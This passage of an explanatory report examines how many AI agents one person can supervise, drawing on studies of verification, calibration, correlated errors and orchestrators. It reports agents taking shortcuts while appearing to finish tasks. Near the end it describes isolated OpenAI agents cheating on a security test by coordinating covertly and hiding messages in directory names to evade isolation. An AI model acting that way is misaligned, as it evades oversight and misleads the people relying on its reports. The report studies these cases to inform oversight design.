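Open-source projects show a similar gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got such pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. At their company, He and colleagues found no such difference in rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

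### What checked a million lines of Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its creator, Jarred Sumner, ported it from the programming language Zig to Rust, keeping its behaviour the same. He used about 50 workflows to port 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026.

Each workflow was a loop in which copies of Anthropic's model Claude did a task, other copies reviewed the result, and a further round applied the corrections. To translate the files faster, Sumner split the work into four parts and assigned 16 copies of Claude to each, 64 in total. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* puts the cost of the whole port at roughly $165,000.

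Sumner's span of control was neither 50 nor 64. He ran the 50 workflows over 11 days, and some had to follow others because Claude could not fix the new code's errors before writing it. During that time he read the workflows' output and changed the loop when he found a fault. When copies of Claude sharing a folder disrupted each other's unfinished work, he had the workflow changed to ban the commands responsible, and that one correction reached every copy. OFFSET's commanders similarly saved time by giving one order to many vehicles.

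He could not have read all the code in that time. A blog post cited by Long and colleagues estimates that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. The port added more than a million lines, which would take at least 417 hours to read, and 11 days have only 264. Most of the checking therefore came from elsewhere:

- The Rust compiler, the program that turns the code into something a computer can run, rejected many kinds of memory error.
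- Bun's existing tests contained about a million separate checks. Because they were written in a third language, Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions.
- At least two copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to look for faults.

The reviewers caught some serious errors in code that the compiler had accepted. But copies of the same model may miss the same errors, so two of them protect less well than two independent reviewers would. The tests do not have that weakness, though they can only detect faults in behaviour that somebody thought to test.

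Sumner's preparation also mattered. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, turned the discussion into a written guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He also had an unusually clear standard of success, because the new program was supposed to do what the old one did. A team designing a new product would have to decide what it should do, and could not check most of those decisions with existing tests.

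This is one practitioner's report, and Sumner has an interest in the result. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used one of the company's models before its release. The programmer Willison (2026) independently checked one of Sumner's claims and found signs in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it uses the Rust version. This is good evidence that the port works well enough to ship, but it doesn't show how many faults remain or whether another engineer could supervise a similar project.

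### Answering for work nobody has read

The third count is the easiest to inflate because a person's responsibility can grow without taking up more time, at least until something goes wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, on a stage of AI adoption with "hundreds to thousands of agents". At that stage, AI starts most of the agents and people step in only for exceptions. Cherny placed Anthropic one stage earlier, so the figure describes where he thinks such work is heading, not a measured span.

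Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to test whether people understand the work they answer for. Independent auditors would select a piece of research or a system change, which might have taken hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted its results would then have to explain it without AI help. They would need to thoroughly understand its design and how the code behaves, though they could divide this knowledge among themselves. If they failed, its development would stop until they had corrected the problem.

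Such a test would limit people's responsibility according to how much they understand, however many agents they direct. It would probably slow development, since staff would have to study code they now approve without reading. The test is only a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for the leading AI developers that requires this kind of understanding as a condition for continuing.

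## Which determinants carry over to AI agents

AI agents take up a supervisor's time in much the same ways as people do, from assigning work to checking it. The amounts of time differ, though, because an agent works faster than a person and can present a mistake as confidently as a correct answer.

| Determinant | Effect on a human supervisor's load | With AI agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | workers learn the job and ask less | the supervisor reuses instructions and tests | carries over if software can check the work |
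| Standard processes | fewer exceptions arise | one written rule reaches every agent | carries over |
| Competence | workers pass up fewer problems | agents must also recognize their own mistakes | changes form |
| Interlocking work | more pairs to coordinate | the same, plus contact the supervisor may not see | carries over |
| Distance | travel and less contact | location makes no difference | falls away |
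| Coaching and morale | regular conversations | coaching becomes editing instructions | morale falls away, coaching changes form |
| Staff assistance | assistants take over part of the load | tests and other agents do so | changes form |

### Checking sets the span

Most of these changes come from verification, or checking whether delivered work is correct and within its instructions. Suppose an agent delivers two outputs an hour, and its supervisor needs six minutes to check each one. The agent or an automatic test flags one in five as doubtful, and settling each of those takes the supervisor another ten minutes. Each agent then requires 2 × 6 = 12 minutes of checking and 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes of settling doubtful cases per hour. At 16 minutes per agent, the supervisor can direct at most three agents.

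If the supervisor checks only the flagged outputs, each agent takes 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 minutes an hour and the span rises to nine. But then nobody reads the unflagged outputs, which are four in every five. The last row of the table adds a random check of one in ten of these.

| What the supervisor checks | Minutes per agent per hour | Feasible span | Outputs nobody reads per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 16.0 | 3 | 0 |
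| Flagged outputs only | 6.4 | 9 | 14.4 |
| Flagged outputs and a tenth of the rest | 7.4 | 8 | 11.5 |

If 5% of the unflagged outputs contain an error, nearly six errors get through in an eight-hour day with nine agents. The random check would find only about one every two days, but it lets the supervisor estimate the error rate. Doing the check means the supervisor can direct one fewer agent.

These spans leave the supervisor little spare time. Three agents take up 80% of the hour, and nine take up 96%. Robot operators performed worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, and staying under that level would reduce the spans to two and six agents.

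Human supervisors learn over the years which parts of a colleague's work need checking, but this is harder to learn with agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents as highly capable in some fields and less so in others. Agents also make up answers, often misstate their confidence and can respond differently when the wording changes slightly.

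How much checking a supervisor can skip depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists how easy the result is to verify and whether it can be undone among the traits that matter. A bad email draft does no harm until someone sends it, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. One person could therefore reasonably direct nine agents that draft emails, though it could be reckless to direct that many if they were paying invoices.

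A supervisor may have to check an agent's steps as well as its output to find faults. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a computational biology laboratory where agents sometimes appeared to complete a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. If checking both took 20 minutes per output instead of six, the supervisor in the example could direct only one agent. Passi and Singh acknowledge that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action.

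### Routine tasks and standard processes

Workers learn from repetition, but an agent often starts from its written instructions each time, so repeating a task may not improve its work. The supervisor saves time by reusing the same instructions and automatic test. If a test takes three hours to write and saves six minutes of checking per output, the supervisor recovers the time spent writing it after 30 outputs, which take one agent 15 hours.

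This works best in programming. Reid and colleagues treat software engineering as an exception because programs can check much of the output and errors show up quickly. Legal work needs a qualified practitioner to verify it, and a long-range plan has no known right answer to compare it with. Even very repetitive work can be slow to check. If an agent summarized a thousand contracts in the same format, somebody would still have to compare each summary with its contract.

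Supervisors can also assign smaller tasks. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) delegated relatively small tasks, so they didn't have to watch the agents work and could review the results more easily. But small tasks also come back for review sooner. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, the chief executive Danjou describes running between five and twenty agents on busy days, each of which finishes in a couple of minutes and needs a decision from him. He admits to approving a sales email he hadn't really read. He can run that many agents partly because he gives each one less attention than he thinks it needs.

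Standard processes carry over more fully. A supervisor can add a new rule to every agent's instructions at once, without holding a training session. Sumner relied on this during the Bun port, when one change to a workflow corrected every copy of the model.

A bad rule spreads just as quickly. A clerk told to reject every form without a middle name would probably question the rule after a few complaints. According to Tomašev and colleagues, current AI systems tend to comply with any request that isn't a hard violation of their safety rules. In a chain of agents, each can pass on a misunderstanding without questioning it. So a supervisor who gets few questions from agents can't conclude that the instructions are clear.

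### Competence and knowing when to ask

Garicano's formula assumes that workers recognize the problems they can't solve, which is risky with agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The median error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, so an early check could have prevented much of the wasted work.

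These figures come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents catch their mistakes, and an AI model did the annotation. Even so, they show that management by exception can fail when agents don't raise exceptions, even if the supervisor has plenty of time to settle them.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much human review different AI systems need. They had 16 systems audit 750 clinical cases, for example by determining whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a percentage confidence. Verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a person, and the rest would stand. The researchers set each system's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed if they could be 95% confident that at least 76% of the final verdicts would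 be right.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to pass, while Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. A hospital whose staff can review 100 cases a day could therefore process about 255 cases with GPT-5.4 and 338 with Sonnet 5.

Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap to how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the 16 systems, this ability had almost no relationship with accuracy, so the most accurate agent is not necessarily the one that allows the widest span.

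The size of the gap is less certain, because a firm can set the threshold only at confidence levels the system outputs. If those levels are widely spaced, the firm may have to review more cases than its target requires. For example, Qwen-3.7-Plus's confidence levels distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than those of the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, but 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3.

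No one actually reviewed the cases, either. The researchers assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which may be too optimistic for overloaded staff. To pass the test, GPT-5.4 would need reviewers to be right at least 80.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 5, which also needed less review.

Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent, as operators of automated aircraft may. If an agent is wrong only once in 200 outputs, its supervisor probably reads them less and less carefully.

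### Work that only looks separate

Graicunas made an exception for subordinates whose tasks have no contact with each other, and developers who give each agent its own files rely on the same exception. But they need to be sure that the agents work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the research nonprofit METR, describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face over several days.

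Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and looking for ways to cheat on it. They communicated through a repository OpenAI had provided for installing software. After OpenAI took a compromised version offline and rebuilt it, the agents put their messages in directory names instead.

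Anyone who assumed the agents were isolated would have budgeted no time for coordination, although 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs. As with Graicunas's totals, most of these pairs may not have mattered. But even a few unexpected connections can be serious if they let agents share stolen passwords or a way to cheat.

The test had reduced safeguards, and many agents treated their tasks as impossible, so the case is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary office. But it shows that agents with separate tasks and workspaces don't always work separately. Supervisors can look for unexpected contact by logging what each agent reads and writes in shared systems.

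Too much contact between agents can also cause problems when it is intended. In an experiment by NTT Research and Harvard, each agent saw a small piece of a national flag, and the group had to identify the country. Adding agents helped at first because together they saw more of the flag, but accuracy fell beyond about 16 agents, as Under30CEO's *More AI Agents Won’t Necessarily Make Enterprise AI Smarter, Study Finds* reports. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* adds that groups could split into camps and that teams of different models did better than teams of a single model. The agents were trying to agree with each other rather than reporting to a supervisor, so 16 isn't a span of control, and the number probably depends on the task.

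### Copies with the same faults

Ten accountants will usually make different mistakes, so one can catch another's. Ten agents may be copies of the same model, and the evidence suggests that their mistakes are much more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors in two answers from the same model. With n copies and a correlation of r, the number of independent estimates they are worth is

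n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

For 30 copies, this gives 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1 independent estimates, so the other 29 copies add almost nothing. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 different models would give about 1.7 independent estimates.

Mixing models therefore has a limited benefit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of them at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

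All of these tests used questions with a fixed answer, and errors in long projects may vary more. Shared faults can also be easier to correct. If one copy misreads dates in an invoice, the others probably do too, and a single new instruction may correct them all. With people, the supervisor would have to check each person's work to find out who makes the mistake.

### Distance, coaching and morale

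Gulick's argument about scattered buildings doesn't apply to agents, because their supervisor never meets them face to face. A supervisor can reach an agent in a distant data centre as easily as one on a laptop.

The supervisor's absence still matters because agents can keep working while the supervisor is away. At two outputs an hour, one agent produces 32 outputs in the 16 hours between working days. Checking them all at the rates in the earlier example would take more than four hours the next morning.

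Coaching agents takes much less time than coaching people, because a supervisor can skip nearly all of the weekly conversations that Harter recommends. Kit Krugman, the chief people officer of a software company, says in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?* (Clark, 2026) that people are far more volatile than agents. Agents still need feedback and direction, but the supervisor can often give both by correcting a file that all the agents use.

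These savings don't necessarily make the job easy. Clark warns that agents tend to fail silently, whereas human subordinates can tell their boss that something seems wrong. She also reports that trying to keep up with agents that never rest can cause mental overload. Brian Elliott, a former technology executive who now advises on the future of work, told her he runs no more than two or three at once. The supervisor's fatigue may therefore limit the span even though the agents have no morale to look after.

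### The case for orchestrators

Lockheed lowered a manager's score if the manager had assistants. For someone directing agents, automatic tests and reviewing agents can do the assistants' job, although a reviewer that is a copy of the worker may have the same faults.

An orchestrator can take over more than an assistant can. A person who gives it one goal for 20 agents has a span of one, because they direct only the orchestrator. The extra layer uses computing time instead of requiring a salary. In the earlier example, 20 agents would produce 40 outputs an hour and flag eight of them. Each flagged output takes a person 16 minutes to settle, so one person can settle only 3.75 an hour, and the orchestrator has to settle more than half of the flagged outputs itself.

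If orchestrators could settle 99% of flagged cases, one person could handle the rest for more than 900 agents. The number of agents would matter much less than the share of cases that reach the person. This is the best argument that orchestrators remove the limit, and it could hold where an independent test can show whether each output is correct.

There is some evidence that delegation among agents improves results. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested three coding agents on 354 tasks, with and without the ability to create and direct sub-agents. On a benchmark that involves writing a complete program from a written description, OpenAI's Codex fully solved 15 of 26 tasks with sub-agents, compared with 9 without them. Sub-agents helped when they did complementary work, tried different solutions or independently checked the main agent's code.

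### How the limit moves

The same study found failures that a human manager would recognize. One agent, Kimi Code, had 40 minutes to rebuild a command-line program. After 17.5 minutes it assigned the program's 22 commands to 20 sub-agents, then waited for all of them to finish, assuming they could take up to two hours. Two finished in time, the deadline cut off the other 18, and the main agent never combined or tested the results. The resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests.

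Sub-agents did particularly badly on small jobs. On tasks that involved fixing one problem in an existing program, they lowered the share solved from 83% to 59% for Claude Code and from 77% to 59% for Kimi Code. Codex solved 71% with or without them. Across the study, using sub-agents multiplied token consumption, the amount of text the models processed, by 1.41 to 3.31. An extra layer of agents costs less than a layer of managers, but the expense can still exceed the benefit.

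An orchestrator may also have a limited span of its own. In the economic model of Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, a supervising agent sees only a noisy measure of its team's output. The variance of the noise is

G(n) × σ² ÷ m,

where n is the number of agents, σ² reflects how hard their performance is to measure, and m is the supervisor's monitoring effort. Ray assumes that G(n) grows faster than n.

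Suppose G(n) = n² and the supervising agent's reward for good results stays the same. The agent's best level of monitoring then rises in proportion to n. Doubling the number of agents doubles the monitoring, but the variance also doubles, because it is proportional to n² ÷ n = n. In a simpler version with no supervising agent, the best team size halves when σ² quadruples. Teams should therefore be smaller where good work is hard to measure, which is also where a person would most want to hand over the checking.

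Ray's result is theoretical, and parts of it fit current systems poorly. The model's agents respond to payments and dislike risk, while a firm usually directs coding agents through instructions. The model also assumes that G(n) grows convexly. If agents work separately and each output has its own test, the noise might grow no faster than the number of agents. Measuring how often orchestrators miss errors with five, ten and twenty agents would help settle this.

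A hierarchy can form among agents without anyone appointing an orchestrator. On the message board in the OpenAI incident, one agent issued about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and agents that received them often delegated further. An organization chart would have shown 1,200 agents on one level.

Even a good orchestrator leaves a person with two problems: the number of cases it passes up and the records they have to review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests that orchestrators should request human review when they detect unusual behaviour or rising costs, but warns that requesting it too often makes the review worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the records are long, dense and rapidly produced.

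The other problem is errors that nobody flags. With 900 agents in the earlier example, 1,440 unflagged outputs an hour would go unread, and at an error rate of 5% they would contain 72 mistakes. Settling flagged cases faster doesn't reduce these mistakes. Unless the orchestrator also finds them, the number of agents a person can direct is limited by how many undetected errors that person will accept, rather than by how many agents they can attend to.

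Tomašev and colleagues ask how many worker agents each orchestrator needs to direct and, separately, how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. A single span figure would obscure this distinction. They give no number for either question. A firm could address the first with more computing power and still misjudge how many agents its experts can oversee.

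METR's three investigators didn't have time to read every message themselves. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would have taken 194 hours, or about eight working days per investigator. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hack, because manual analysis was "completely infeasible" in the time. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any.

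A firm could test how far to trust an orchestrator by hiding, say, 50 known mistakes among its agents' outputs and counting how many the orchestrator corrects or flags for the supervisor. If it misses ten, a supervisor who reads only what it flags should expect to miss about a fifth of similar mistakes. The firm could then repeat the test with an orchestrator built on a different model to see whether it misses the same ten.
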